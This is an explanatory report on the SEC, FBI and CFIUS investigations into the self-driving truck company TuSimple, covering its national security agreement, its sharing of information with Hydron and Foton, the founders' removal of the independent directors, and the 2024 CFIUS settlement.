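# Federal investigations of TuSimple by the SEC, FBI and CFIUS

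## Why was TuSimple under a national security agreement?

TuSimple was an American developer of self-driving trucks, based in San Diego with a second team in China. It listed on the Nasdaq in April 2021 and changed its name to CreateAI in December 2024. From 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) investigated its dealings with Hydron, a truck startup run by one of its founders, and whether it had passed restricted technology to China.

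On 18 February 2022, TuSimple signed a National Security Agreement with the US government, accepting limits on who could see its data and technology. These contractual limits covered much of the technology at issue. After that date, sharing certain material with a partner in China could breach the agreement, even if the same exchange would have been routine a year earlier.

### The company and its founders

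Mo Chen and Xiaodi Hou founded TuSimple in 2015, after Sina, the Chinese media company that controls the social network Weibo, brought them together. The fullest account of those years is in *White Marble LLC v. Mo Chen*, where a Delaware judge made findings of fact after a trial over a later dispute between the two founders about voting rights (Fioravanti, 2025). Sina had financed Hou's previous startup, an online advertising business named CogTu. When CogTu's money ran out, a Sina executive began talks with Hou about a new venture and introduced him to Chen in 2014.

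Sina was also TuSimple's first outside investor. It invested through an affiliate, Sun Dream, which bought preferred stock in 2017. Sina's chief executive, Charles Chao, joined TuSimple's board in 2019, and Sina's chief financial officer, Bonnie Yi Zhang, joined in September 2020. Hou ran research and development as chief technology officer. Chen was chief executive until September 2020, when Cheng Lu replaced him and Chen became executive chairman.

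TuSimple's product was a truck that could drive itself on mapped freight routes. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2020) describes two aims: "Level 4" autonomy, in which the vehicle does all the driving under conditions fixed in advance, and a network of terminals whose users would pay by the mile. In the summer of 2021 the company had 1,040 employees and 70 test trucks, 50 in the US and 20 in China, according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple discloses specifics of federal ownership probe*. Each truck still carried a safety driver and an engineer.

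TuSimple lost $178 million in 2020 and had raised about $800 million from U.S. and Asian investors, including UPS, Nvidia and Sun Dream, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese-Backed Self-Driving Truck Startup TuSimple Files for US IPO* (2021). The Nasdaq listing raised $1.35 billion, of which about $270 million went to Sun Dream for shares it sold.

The founders kept control through a special class of stock. Each of their Class B shares carried ten votes, while each Class A share, which the public could buy, carried one. TuSimple's *Quarterly Report* (2021) put their combined voting power at about 63% after the listing. Based on the share counts in TuSimple's *Proxy Statement* (2022), the 24 million Class B shares made up less than 11% of all shares in April 2022 but carried about 55% of the votes, not counting any Class A stock the founders also held. Together, Chen and Hou could decide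 who sat on the board.

### What the SEC, the FBI and CFIUS can do

The SEC enforces securities law, including the rules on what a listed company must tell its investors. It can bring civil suits against a company or its executives to seek fines, the return of illegal gains, or a court order barring someone from serving as a director. The FBI investigates crimes, which in a case like this could include fraud or the theft of trade secrets, and passes its evidence to Justice Department prosecutors, who decide whether to bring charges.

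CFIUS is an interagency body, chaired by the Treasury, that reviews certain foreign investments solely for their effect on national security, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The Departments of Defense, Justice, State, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security are also members. CFIUS reviews are civil and confidential. The committee can clear a deal, clear it on conditions that the parties accept in a written agreement, or recommend that the President prohibit it. If the deal has already closed, the President can make the foreign investor sell.

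CFIUS can also fine a company up to the value of the original transaction for breaking an agreement, according to The China Project's *Self-driving trucks with Chinese ties face a long road ahead*. Such fines had been rare and small. Before CFIUS issued penalty guidelines in late 2022, it had made only two public, for $750,000 and $1 million.

CFIUS cannot prosecute anyone, so any criminal case would have had to come from the Justice Department. FreightWaves' *TuSimple denies report of push for espionage investigation* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that at least one member of the committee had urged an espionage investigation of TuSimple's leaders. TuSimple denied the report.

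### The first CFIUS review

CFIUS normally learns of a deal when the parties file a notice, but it also looks for deals that nobody reported. An article posted by the law firm Morgan Lewis cites TuSimple as an early example of that search. James Mullen, TuSimple's chief legal officer, said in Bloomberg News' *TuSimple Agrees to US Oversight, Concluding Probe* that the company already had the government's attention when he joined in October 2020, though the discussions were "very broad" then.

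CFIUS made its request specific on 1 March 2021, some weeks before the listing, when it asked TuSimple for a written notice about Sun Dream's 2017 purchase of preferred stock. TuSimple and Sina filed one jointly. Most press accounts therefore name Sun Dream's stake as the cause of the review. Zhang (2022), in *TuSimple to Shed Two Chinese Board Members at US Gov’t Request*, wrote that TuSimple came under scrutiny because Sun Dream had owned 20% of it before the listing, and FreightWaves' *US takes limited oversight of TuSimple as foreign investment probe ends* gave the same reason.

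In an August 2021 filing, TuSimple said CFIUS had recently identified the transaction under review as the 2017 acquisition of TuSimple LLC's US business by Tusimple (Cayman) Limited, "rather than the Sina Investment". CreateAI's *Consolidated Financial Statements*, issued in March 2026, still link the national security agreement to that acquisition, which they say took place in two steps, on 1 March and 4 April 2017.

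On paper, the acquisition looks like a routine reorganization. Hou had set up TuSimple LLC in California in late 2015 to buy equipment and sign contracts while the startup was getting established. In 2017 the LLC transferred its tangible assets to a new subsidiary of TuSimple's parent at the time, a Cayman Islands company, and dissolved. Chen, Hou and Sun Dream then held a majority of the Cayman company's shares. Hou is a US citizen and Chen is a Canadian citizen.

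The two explanations are fairly compatible. CFIUS has authority over deals in which a foreign person acquires an interest in a US business, but Sun Dream had bought shares in a Cayman company. The US business was the LLC, which came under foreign ownership when the Cayman company, with Sun Dream among its main shareholders, took over its assets. Most likely, Sun Dream's stake drew the government's attention and the LLC acquisition gave CFIUS a transaction it could review. Several terms of the eventual agreement target Sina by name, which supports this reading. It is still an inference, because CFIUS published no reasons and TuSimple never said why the committee had changed the deal under review.

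The figures reported for Sun Dream's stake can also mislead. The 20% is its share of TuSimple's equity before the listing. By August 2021 it held only 5.8% of the votes, because it had sold stock at the listing and its remaining shares carried one vote each, while the founders' shares carried ten. TuSimple added that a US citizen ultimately controlled Sun Dream and that every member of TuSimple's board was a US or Canadian citizen. TuSimple may have meant to suggest that there was little foreign influence to worry about, but CFIUS was not persuaded.

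The rules allowed 45 days for a review and another 45 for an investigation, but the process ran well past that and ended on 18 February 2022. Lu called the result "a clean bill of health", and TuSimple reported that the government had found that no national security concerns remained unresolved. But CreateAI states that the company entered into the agreement to resolve risks that CFIUS had identified, so the concerns were resolved only on condition that TuSimple kept to its terms.

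### The terms of the agreement

The full text of the National Security Agreement is not public. Outsiders know about it only from TuSimple's summary in a securities filing, remarks by its executives, later company documents and the Delaware ruling. These sources agree on the main terms.

The agreement required TuSimple to limit access to certain data. Mullen told Bloomberg News that this included restricting the China division's access to the source code and algorithms for the company's autonomous trucks. He acknowledged that CFIUS had been concerned about the China team using technology developed in the US. But he said the US side had not been sharing source code or algorithms with that team, which worked more on automating trucks at ports than on highway driving. By his account, the agreement mostly formalized an existing separation.

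The agreement also restricted the transfer of a category of intellectual property called Covered IP. The published documents do not list what this category includes, so an outsider who knows that TuSimple gave a particular file to another company cannot tell whether the agreement covered it.

To implement the limits, TuSimple had to adopt a technology control plan and appoint a security officer. A technology control plan generally sets out in writing who may use which systems and files, and how the company checks compliance. Under agreements of this type, the security officer is usually an employee who handles day-to-day compliance.

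A Security Director, who had a seat on TuSimple's board, ranked above the security officer. Reed Werner, a former Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense who had also worked at Goldman Sachs, took the post in April 2022. The government had a say in who could hold it. When TuSimple later named Michael Mosier Security Director, it said that he had gone through extensive background checks and that CFIUS had to state that it did not object (TuSimple, 2022).

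The Security Director chaired a new board committee, the Government Security Committee, which oversaw compliance with the agreement. Its early members included Hou, who sat on it in 2022 while he was running the company. By January 2023, all three independent directors then on the board had seats on it, after federal vetting that TuSimple (2023) described as extensive.

TuSimple had to periodically meet with and report to the Treasury and Defense Departments, which monitored the agreement on behalf of CFIUS and were responsible for enforcing it.

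The remaining terms dealt with Sina. Chao and Zhang would leave the board when their terms expired at the 2022 annual meeting. Sun Dream agreed not to nominate replacements or increase its holding, but it did not have to sell the shares it already had. Fioravanti said the agreement was meant to insulate the board from Sina's influence.

This was a moderate outcome, and Mullen was pleased that TuSimple could keep developing its technology internationally. But the published terms left two routes of influence open. The terms did not change the founders' ten-vote shares, so the two men could still replace the directors meant to oversee the company, including Werner, and they used that power in November 2022. The terms also covered Sina's position inside TuSimple but, as far as outsiders can tell, not other truck companies that Sina or the founders might back.

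### Hydron

One such company, Hydron, already existed. Chen founded it in 2021, while he was still TuSimple's executive chairman, to design and build hydrogen-powered freight trucks. It was previously called Turing Auto. The trucks were to be "autonomous-ready", meaning that they could be fitted with a self-driving system like the one TuSimple made. The two companies were therefore natural partners, and Hydron had an obvious use for TuSimple's know-how.

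Hydron's nationality is ambiguous. The China Project reported that the company was based in Ontario, California, and registered in both Hong Kong and Delaware. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that most of Hydron's operations were in China, where Chen spent most of his time. Fioravanti described Hydron as a Chinese truck manufacturer.

Fioravanti identified Chen as Hydron's founder and majority owner, and Sina as a backer. The China Project wrote in one passage that TuSimple's founders, plural, had set up Hydron, but elsewhere the same article names only Chen, as do CreateAI's accounts and the court ruling. There is no good evidence that Hou co-founded Hydron.

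Sina was therefore leaving the board of one self-driving truck company while it backed another. Bloomberg's *Saga of Chinese Trucking Firm Exposes US National Security Gaps* (2025) describes a farewell dinner of sorts between Chao and TuSimple's American leaders at a San Diego steakhouse in June 2022, where Chao showed the chief executive a marketing video on his phone of a Hydron self-driving truck crossing a desert.

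Chen stepped down as TuSimple's executive chairman in March 2022, when Lu also left and Hou became chief executive and chairman. In April TuSimple announced that Chen would not stand for re-election to the board, and his term ended with the annual meeting on 9 June. FreightWaves reported that he publicly launched Hydron that month, with himself as chief executive.

By mid-2022, Chen held no office at TuSimple. He still owned 12 million Class B shares, which gave him about 27% of the votes based on the April share count. He also ran and controlled a company that could use TuSimple's technology.

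## What did TuSimple share with Hydron, and what did it tell investors?

In July 2022, a month after Chen left the board, TuSimple's audit committee opened an internal investigation that came to focus on Hydron. The committee consists of directors who oversee the accounts and must approve deals with insiders. The public knows the investigation's results mainly from two securities filings, a Form 8-K of 31 October 2022 and a delayed quarterly report from mid-2023. In both, TuSimple admitted that its staff had worked for Hydron and that it had given Hydron confidential information. TuSimple described that information differently in each filing and did not list its contents in either.

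### The two findings in the 8-K

Listed companies file a Form 8-K to tell investors promptly about major events. TuSimple filed one to report Hou's dismissal and included what the investigation had found so far. The publication exechange (2022), which covers executive departures, quoted that passage at length.

The first finding is that TuSimple employees spent paid hours working for Hydron during 2021. TuSimple valued those hours at less than $300,000, but it did not describe the work or say how many people were involved.

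In 2022, while TuSimple was considering Hydron as a manufacturer of trucks for its system, it gave confidential information to Hydron and to Hydron partners that TuSimple did not name. Neither side had yet signed a non-disclosure agreement. The two companies signed one afterwards, but TuSimple said it did not know whether Hydron had shared or published the information in the meantime.

Nobody had brought either matter to the audit committee or told the Government Security Committee about the information sharing. Hou was a member of the security committee, but TuSimple did not say whether he knew about the exchange.

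Some press reports linked the two findings. NBC Los Angeles reported that the same employees who had worked for Hydron shared the information. TuSimple did not link them in the 8-K, and the two events happened in different years.

TuSimple said only that it "believes" both findings, based on an investigation that was still under way, and no court or agency had tested them. But they are the firmest public facts about the Hydron dealings, because they were damaging admissions that TuSimple repeated in mid-2023, after the founders had replaced the directors in charge of the investigation.

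TuSimple also said in the 8-K that it believed the information was unrelated to the patents or intangible assets on its balance sheet. Investors could learn little from this about whether Hydron had received valuable secrets, because most of TuSimple's were not on the balance sheet. Patents are public, and TuSimple recorded research and development costs as expenses when they arose, so software that its own engineers wrote would mostly not have appeared as an asset. According to its *Form 10-Q* for the quarter, TuSimple spent $249 million on research and development in the first nine months of 2022. The balance sheet at the end of that period has no separate line for intangible assets, and "other assets" came to only about $5 million. TuSimple also said it had not been able to determine the value of the information, "if any".

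### Why such a small sum had to be disclosed

SEC rules require a listed company to disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, senior executive or large shareholder has a material interest. In 2021 Chen was all three, as TuSimple's executive chairman and the owner of more than 10% of its stock, and he had founded the company that received the work. Brad Buss, TuSimple's lead independent director, told analysts on 1 November 2022 that the hours were worth more than the disclosure threshold, according to a machine transcript, AllMind's *Q3 2022 TuSimple Holdings Inc Earnings Call* (2022). The hours were therefore worth between $120,000 and $300,000.

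Companies normally report such transactions in their annual report or proxy statement, so TuSimple should have disclosed the 2021 hours in the documents it issued in early 2022, but it did not. It also failed to get the audit committee's approval for the arrangement, which its code of conduct required.

The threshold is low because the rule is aimed at conflicts of interest. When the same person has a stake on both sides of a deal, nobody may be bargaining for the other shareholders, so they need to know about the deal even if the amount is trivial to the company. The amount was trivial to TuSimple, which had about 1,000 people in research and development in 2021 and spent $205 million on that work in the first nine months. That is roughly $270,000 per person over a full year, so by that measure Hydron received about one employee-year of work.

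The $300,000 figure is also a poor guide to what Hydron learned, because it measures the cost of employees' time. An engineer could explain in one afternoon, for a few hundred dollars in pay, something that took TuSimple years to work out, while a year of routine work might have transferred nothing of value. The figure also covers only the hours worked in 2021. TuSimple assigned no value to the information it handed over in 2022, so the figure does not measure the Hydron dealings as a whole.

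In the later quarterly report, TuSimple blamed the disclosure failure on "a lack of understanding among Company personnel" of its policy on related-party transactions. It called this a material weakness, meaning a flaw serious enough that its accounts could contain a significant error, and promised training. Misunderstanding the policy may well explain the conduct of the staff who did the work, but it is a less convincing explanation for Chen's. Shareholders who later sued noted in *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2024) that his employment agreement barred him from outside business that would create a conflict of interest with TuSimple.

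### Hou's dismissal

The board dismissed Hou as chief executive, president and chief technology officer on Sunday, 30 October 2022. It also removed him as chairman and from the Government Security Committee, but he remained a director. Ersin Yumer, the head of operations, became interim chief executive.

TuSimple linked Hou's firing to the audit committee's investigation but did not say what he had done wrong. In a statement carried by FreightWaves' *TuSimple details reasons for firing CEO in SEC filing*, the independent directors said they no longer trusted Hou's judgment or his ability to run the company. The shareholders' motion quotes the company as also citing a "lack of candor and transparency with the Board".

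TuSimple did not accuse Hou in the 8-K of assigning staff to Hydron or approving the release of information, but two other accounts went further. A subheading in the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California self-driving truck firm TuSimple fires CEO* gave the sharing of confidential information as the reason for his dismissal. The shareholders wrote in their motion that the audit committee had found that Hou arranged the paid hours. In 2021, when the employees did the work, Hou was chief technology officer, Cheng Lu was chief executive and Chen was executive chairman.

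The board dismissed Hou "without cause", which meant he could collect severance pay if he resigned as a director. An analyst on the November call asked how this fitted with a loss of trust and an open investigation. Buss replied that dismissal for cause generally must meet fairly high standards. The board had evidently decided it could not work with Hou, but it was not claiming to have proved serious misconduct.

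Hou replied on LinkedIn the next day. He called the board's processes and conclusions "questionable at best", said he had cooperated fully, and denied any wrongdoing. He predicted that the facts would vindicate him. Buss told analysts that Hou was speaking only for himself and had no authority to make statements for the company.

TuSimple's shares fell 46% on Monday, 31 October, from $6.31 to $3.43. They had sold for $40 at the listing 18 months earlier. The new price valued the company at about $770 million, less than the $1.07 billion it held in cash and short-term investments. It is hard to say how much of the fall was due to the Hydron findings, because investors were also reacting to the loss of the chief executive and to news of the federal inquiries, which The Wall Street Journal had reported on Sunday, around the time of the board meeting. The independent directors said the press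 coverage had played no part in their decision.

### How the description of the information changed

TuSimple's account became more reassuring over the following months. In Transport Topics' *TuSimple Says It Didn’t Share Tech With China-Linked Hydron*, spokeswoman Megan Strader said TuSimple gave the same type of information to other potential truck makers so that they could build vehicles compatible with its system. She said an outsider could not use it to replicate the autonomous driving software. The company also said that the employees who had worked for Hydron had not shared proprietary technology.

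The defense is plausible. TuSimple did not plan to build its own trucks, so it needed a manufacturer to produce one with suitable sensors, brakes and steering, and it was already working with Navistar on such a truck. A manufacturer would presumably need to know where the sensors go, how much power the computers draw and how the software sends commands to the brakes. None of that requires access to the software itself. But Strader limited her statement to the information "that we have seen", and the investigation was still open.

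By the time TuSimple filed its delayed report in mid-2023, Chen was executive chairman again, so the company was describing dealings with its own chairman's other company, Hydron. It wrote that, on the facts reviewed to date, the information shared by its "U.S.-based businesses" was not source code and did not include confidential information from partners or suppliers. It also wrote that the information was consistent with what it normally shared with vendors.

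The new text left out the 8-K's statements that the Government Security Committee had not known about the sharing, that Hydron might have passed the information on, and that TuSimple could not determine the information's value. TuSimple may have dropped them only to save space, since it referred readers back to the 8-K. It was more candid in one respect, now acknowledging that even its evaluation of Hydron as a manufacturer should have gone to the audit committee.

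The biggest gap in the assurance is that it covers only the US business. It leaves out anything that TuSimple's Chinese business gave to Hydron, whether that business had developed the material itself or received it from San Diego. In the same report, TuSimple wrote that CFIUS was asking about information its US business had shared with its Chinese business, as well as with Hydron and Hydron's partners. The limit may simply reflect the National Security Agreement, which was concerned with American technology leaving the US side. And if Mullen was right in early 2022 that the China team did not receive American source code or algorithms, that team had none to pass on. But investors could not tell from the report what the Chinese business had given to Hydron.

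The assurance that the shared material was "not source code" is also narrow, because design drawings, specifications, test results and driving data can all be valuable. It doesn't settle whether TuSimple broke the National Security Agreement, because the definition of Covered IP is not public. Sharing data with truck makers can also be harmful. In *TuSimple sent sensitive self-driving data to China after US national security agreement*, Bellan (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that TuSimple had sent another truck maker, the Chinese company Foton, what amounted to a blueprint of its system.

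The comparison with vendors is also weak because TuSimple had no non-disclosure agreement with Hydron when it shared the information. A company normally gives a vendor confidential data under such an agreement, and TuSimple had told investors that it generally relied on them to protect its secrets. In the later report, TuSimple wrote that it was not currently "party to any agreement with Hydron". It may have meant only commercial agreements. If it meant the words literally, the non-disclosure agreement was no longer in force, and TuSimple did not say whether Hydron still had to keep the information secret.

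### The trade-secret claims

Two shareholders, Norman and Judith Wilhoite, made a much more serious accusation in December 2023. They filed a derivative suit on TuSimple's behalf against Hou, Chen, Lu, Chao and Hydron. Their *Verified Shareholder Derivative Complaint* (2023) alleges that Hou took technical data, blueprints and schematics without authorization and transferred them to Hydron, enabling it to replicate TuSimple's technology. It also alleges that Chen recruited TuSimple employees, including senior executives, who received Hydron shares while still on TuSimple's payroll.

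These are allegations, and the Wilhoites did not identify a particular file or the date of a transfer. They defined the trade secrets broadly, to include source code, designs, specifications, status reports and general know-how. They based their case on TuSimple's own admissions and on an inference from timing. Chen founded Hydron in March 2021, and it was soon advertising "autonomous ready" trucks, whereas TuSimple had spent more than seven years developing its technology. The Wilhoites argued that Hydron could not have moved so fast without help.

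The comparison is shaky, because the two companies may not have been making the same thing. Hydron described its trucks as carrying the sensors, computers and backup controls that self-driving requires. When a reporter asked Chen whether TuSimple would supply the autonomous technology, he replied that the trucks were "software agnostic" and could run on various companies' systems. The Wilhoites called this an evasion, but it is also consistent with TuSimple's position in court that Hydron built the vehicles and left the driving software to others. However, Hydron promised trucks "equipped with L4 autonomous driving technology" in its launch announcement, and the video that Chao showed in San Diego in June 2022 featured a Hydron truck driving itself, which must have been using some company's software.

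TuSimple argued that the Wilhoites had not shown that any theft had occurred or was imminent. Judge Roger Benitez nevertheless issued a temporary restraining order on 23 January 2024, barring the defendants from giving TuSimple's trade secrets to Hydron or sending them abroad. In the US District Court for the Southern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order and for Expedited Discovery* (2024), he found that the circumstantial evidence raised "serious questions" and that misappropriation was likely without an order, "if it has not occurred already". This was enough for a short emergency order, which does not require direct proof, but it was not a finding that anyone had stolen trade secrets.

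Benitez also ordered TuSimple to produce documents identifying any proprietary information that had gone to Hydron, but only the plaintiffs' lawyers could see them. He refused to order the quick release of material from the internal investigation. The parties agreed to settle in December 2024 (*TuSimple Derivative Litigation Stipulation of Settlement*, 2024), so the case never went to trial on whether Hydron had received trade secrets.

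## What did each agency investigate, and how did it end?

On 30 October 2022, the day the board dismissed Hou, The Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI, the SEC and CFIUS were investigating TuSimple's relationship with Hydron. According to a summary in the Times of San Diego, officials were examining whether TuSimple and its executives, particularly Hou, had broken securities law and breached their duties by failing to disclose the relationship properly. They were also examining whether TuSimple had shared US-developed technology with Hydron, and whether doing so was fraud.

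The Journal cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. TuSimple replied that it knew of no FBI or SEC investigation, according to Reuters' *TuSimple probed by FBI, SEC over ties to Chinese startup* (2022). None of the three agencies commented for Reuters' *TuSimple's Hou says he was removed as chair, CEO without cause*.

TuSimple's reply may well have been accurate, because investigators can examine a company for months before they contact it. But TuSimple soon confirmed much of the report. It disclosed a request for information from the SEC on 7 November, and in mid-2023 it said it was cooperating with a CFIUS inquiry. The evidence for the FBI's involvement is weaker because it comes from the Journal's unnamed sources.

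### The removal of the independent directors

CFIUS soon had a second matter to investigate, the removal of all four of TuSimple's independent directors. On 10 November 2022, Hou and Chen used their majority of the votes to remove Brad Buss, Karen Francis, Michelle Sterling and Reed Werner by written consent, which allows majority shareholders to act without a meeting.

Hou, now the only board member, appointed Chen and Cheng Lu as directors. The board then replaced Ersin Yumer with Lu as chief executive and made Chen executive chairman. The day before the removals, Hou had signed an agreement that let Chen vote Hou's shares, giving him 59% of the voting power, according to FreightWaves.

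Werner's removal left the company without a Security Director and the Government Security Committee without members. Hou was no longer on the committee, because the old board had taken him off it when it dismissed him.

TuSimple rebuilt its board in December. James Lu joined as an independent director on the 7th, followed by Wendy Hayes and Michael Mosier on the 15th. Mosier, who had held national security posts at the Treasury, the Justice Department and the White House, became Security Director.

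For about five weeks, TuSimple therefore had no Security Director to oversee what passed between it and Hydron, while Chen was TuSimple's executive chairman and Hydron's chief executive. There is no public evidence that anyone used the gap to transfer technology, but the agreement had created the post to guard against that risk.

### The CFIUS settlement

The monitoring agencies (the Treasury and Defense Departments) ran two inquiries, one into whether the removal of the directors had violated the agreement and the other into whether TuSimple had transferred Covered IP to third parties.

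The technology inquiry probably came first, because the Journal reported that CFIUS was looking at information sharing before the founders removed anyone. TuSimple's delayed quarterly report from mid-2023 covers only that inquiry in its notes on regulatory investigations. CreateAI describes both inquiries in its March 2026 accounts but does not say when either began.

The agencies issued a notice of penalty over the removals but, according to CreateAI, never issued one over Covered IP. A settlement signed on 17 May 2024 closed both inquiries.

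Press reports usually give the fine as $6 million, while CFIUS's enforcement page lists $8.5 million, which appears to be the maximum TuSimple could have owed. TuSimple agreed to pay $6.0 million, plus another $2.5 million "if transfer of Covered IP is not certified as required". CreateAI wrote that the certification had taken place by the end of 2024, so it recorded only the $6.0 million as an expense.

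CFIUS does not name TuSimple on that page, so the identification is based on the details of the case and the penalty amounts. The entry describes a 2024 case in which a company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, leaving the Security Director position vacant and the board's security committee "defunct". It also mentions an inquiry into transfers of intellectual property to third parties. It is very unlikely that another company had the same history and the same total penalty in the same year.

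CreateAI does not explain what the certification involved. TuSimple may have had to move the Covered IP somewhere the agencies considered safe and then certify that it had done so. In another 2024 case, CFIUS made part of an $18 million penalty depend on later conduct, agreeing that it might waive that part if the parties completed a sale and other remedies. But the certification could also have been a certified account of past transfers. Either way, the agencies tied money to the handling of Covered IP even though they had not issued a penalty notice about it.

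CFIUS and the company also describe the outcome differently. CFIUS determined that the majority shareholders had "orchestrated an initiative" to remove the directors, and concluded that the company had breached the agreement. The company did not admit a violation. According to Self Drive News' *TuSimple reaches agreement on CFIUS investigation*, TuSimple announced a settlement over "temporary vacancies in key security positions", which readers might have taken to mean that it had been slow to fill some jobs.

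CFIUS found that the company had failed to ensure that anyone was doing, or could do, the oversight work that the agreement assigned to the Security Director and the committee. This conclusion did not depend on whether the founders had the right to remove directors. CreateAI's accounts describe the founders as "exercising their rights as significant Company shareholders", which may be correct as a matter of corporate law.

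The company paid the fine, so part of the cost fell on public shareholders who had no say in the removals. The fine was small for TuSimple, at less than 2% of its operating expenses in 2024, but large by CFIUS's standards. Only two of the nine penalties on the enforcement page, which go back to 2018, are bigger. One is the $18 million penalty, and the other is a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile. CFIUS concluded that T-Mobile's violations had harmed national security, but it said only that the breach in the $8.5 million case had increased the risk.

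### The transfers to Foton

A year after the settlement, the Journal published a much more detailed account of what TuSimple had sent to China. The newspaper said it had seen hundreds of pages of company correspondence about dealings with Foton, a truck maker owned by the Chinese state through BAIC Group. Bellan summarized the findings for TechCrunch, and OODA Loop's *The Self-Driving Truck Startup That Siphoned Trade Secrets to Chinese Companies* reproduced the opening paragraphs of the Journal's article.

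According to the Journal, TuSimple sent Foton a large amount of data about a week after signing the National Security Agreement in February 2022. Foton wanted data from TuSimple's many test drives around Texas. "They want a lot of details," a US-based employee wrote to a colleague. The transfers continued until TuSimple's deadline for complying with the agreement, six months after it signed. If those dates are right, TuSimple was still sharing data after the audit committee opened its own investigation in July.

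TuSimple's staff sent partners technical instructions on server dimensions, brake designs, sensors, steering, power supply and chips by email, Slack and video call. Most of this is consistent with the company's earlier defense of what it gave Hydron. The data from the Texas test drives is harder to explain that way because it records how the system performed on the road.

The Journal also reported that employees had routinely downloaded self-driving source code written by their American counterparts. This contradicts Mullen's statement in early 2022 that the China team had not been receiving source code. Bellan's summary does not give dates for the downloads. They could have broken the agreement if they happened in late 2022, but not if they happened in 2021, before it was made.

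The Journal reported that TuSimple had negotiated a deal in 2021 under which Hydron and Foton would develop autonomous trucks, so Foton may be one of the unnamed Hydron partners that received confidential information in 2022. It also reported that Foton had agreed to work with a Chinese military university on self-driving technology. That agreement helps explain why the transfers worried people in Washington, but it is not evidence that TuSimple's data reached the military.

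Hou, who now runs the self-driving truck company Bot Auto, denied that TuSimple had shared protected US data, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

The Journal reported that CFIUS had investigated the data sharing and found that it did not technically violate the agreement. This is plausible because, if the agreement gave TuSimple six months to put its controls in place, transfers during that period could have been allowed even though they defeated much of its purpose.

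CFIUS was more guarded, writing that the settlement "also resolved" its investigation of potential additional violations involving intellectual property. A settlement can resolve an allegation without anyone deciding whether it was true. CreateAI wrote that it had received no notice of penalty, but that does not mean it was found to have complied. CFIUS states on its enforcement page that a violation does not necessarily lead to a fine. The agencies sometimes send a company a letter saying they have determined that it broke its terms, without seeking a penalty. One of CFIUS's examples is a failure to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property.

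There is no sign that TuSimple received such a letter. But the public documents are consistent with CFIUS finding no violation, finding a minor one, or making no finding at all. The Journal may have had better information from its sources, but no official document confirms the press report that CFIUS cleared the transfers.

The official descriptions may leave out part of the inquiry. In mid-2023 CFIUS was also asking what TuSimple's US business had shared with its Chinese business, but CFIUS and CreateAI now mention only transfers to third parties. Neither has said publicly what the agencies concluded about sharing within the company, which would include the reported source code downloads.

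### The SEC investigation

The SEC's inquiry has produced the fewest public results of the three. On 7 November 2022, TuSimple disclosed in its delayed quarterly report that it had itself contacted the SEC in connection with the 8-K about Hydron and had received an initial request for information. The SEC later subpoenaed company documents from TuSimple and from some of its current and former directors and officers, whom TuSimple did not name.

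CreateAI gave a later starting date in its 2026 accounts, where it wrote that staff of the SEC's enforcement division began their investigation in December 2022. SEC staff can ask a company for information informally, but they need a formal order to issue subpoenas. It is likely that the November request was informal and the formal investigation began in December, although CreateAI does not say this.

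The SEC investigated two subjects. The first was the possible related-party transaction with Hydron. TuSimple had already conceded most of the facts in its 8-K, so the SEC mainly had to determine who had known about the work and why the company had not disclosed it.

CreateAI's description of that work has become more favorable to the company. In the 8-K, TuSimple did not describe the 2021 work and mentioned evaluating Hydron as a manufacturer only in connection with 2022. In the 2026 accounts, CreateAI says the work was done "to consider a potential OEM relationship", where OEM means a manufacturer. That would make the hours look more like ordinary research into a supplier. But a company evaluating a supplier is working for itself, so this explanation fits poorly with work "performed for Hydron".

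The second subject was whether TuSimple had shared information between the US and China in ways the National Security Agreement did not permit, including intellectual property shared as part of the Hydron relationship. This overlapped with the CFIUS inquiry, but CFIUS had to decide whether TuSimple had kept to its contract with the government. The SEC protects investors, so it would presumably have wanted to know whether TuSimple's public statements about the agreement were accurate. The CFIUS settlement did not bind the SEC, and a company can mislead investors about a contract even if it complies with the contract's terms.

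CreateAI reported no charges, settlement or closure in the March 2026 accounts, writing only that it "does not have any additional update or information". The investigation had begun more than three years earlier. The SEC may have dropped it, or the case may still have been open. The SEC often ends investigations without a public announcement, and CreateAI did not say that it had been told this one had ended.

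The SEC generally has five years to seek civil fines. TuSimple's failure to disclose the Hydron work dates from early 2022, so the deadline for fines over that omission falls in early 2027 unless the company has agreed to an extension.

### The FBI and the Justice Department

Around 1 February 2023, in the second report of a possible criminal case, the Journal wrote that people connected with CFIUS had urged the Justice Department to consider economic espionage charges. Bamboo Works' *TuSimple Nearing End of the Road With Economic Espionage Allegations?* named the executives involved as Chen, Hou and Lu. FreightWaves reported that the recommendation was made in late 2022 out of concern that the three had improperly transferred technology to a Chinese startup.

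News outlets disagreed about who had made the recommendation. Bamboo Works attributed it to CFIUS as a whole, Caixin's *TuSimple Denies Media Report of U.S. Spying Probe* (2023) to representatives of the committee, and FreightWaves to at least one member. The narrower versions are more likely to be right because, according to FreightWaves, CFIUS has no authority to recommend criminal charges, but any of its member agencies can approach the Justice Department. The Justice Department is itself a member, so it could learn of the committee's concerns without a formal referral.

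TuSimple said it was in regular contact with CFIUS and that the anonymous sources' allegations were "not consistent with our discussions with them". This was a weak denial, because TuSimple could describe those discussions truthfully without knowing about a referral. Officials who wanted prosecutors to consider charges against a company's leaders would have had good reason not to tell the company.

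Economic espionage would also have been hard to prove. Under federal law, it means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. Hydron was a private startup with private backers, so a transfer to Hydron alone might not have been enough. Foton's state ownership would have made the foreign benefit easier to prove. Prosecutors would still have had to show that the executives lacked the authority to share the information, which is harder when the suspects run the company that owns it. An ordinary charge of trade secret theft would not have required a benefit to a foreign government, but prosecutors would still have had to prove that the executives lacked authority.

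The Journal's Foton story led to a new request for a criminal investigation. On 28 May 2025, Senator Josh Hawley (2025) wrote to Attorney General Pam Bondi, urging the Justice Department to investigate TuSimple for possible export control violations and unauthorized technology transfers to China. He asked whether TuSimple had given protected information to Hydron, Foton or BAIC, and which infractions the $6 million settlement covered. He also asked whether such agreements adequately controlled high-risk companies.

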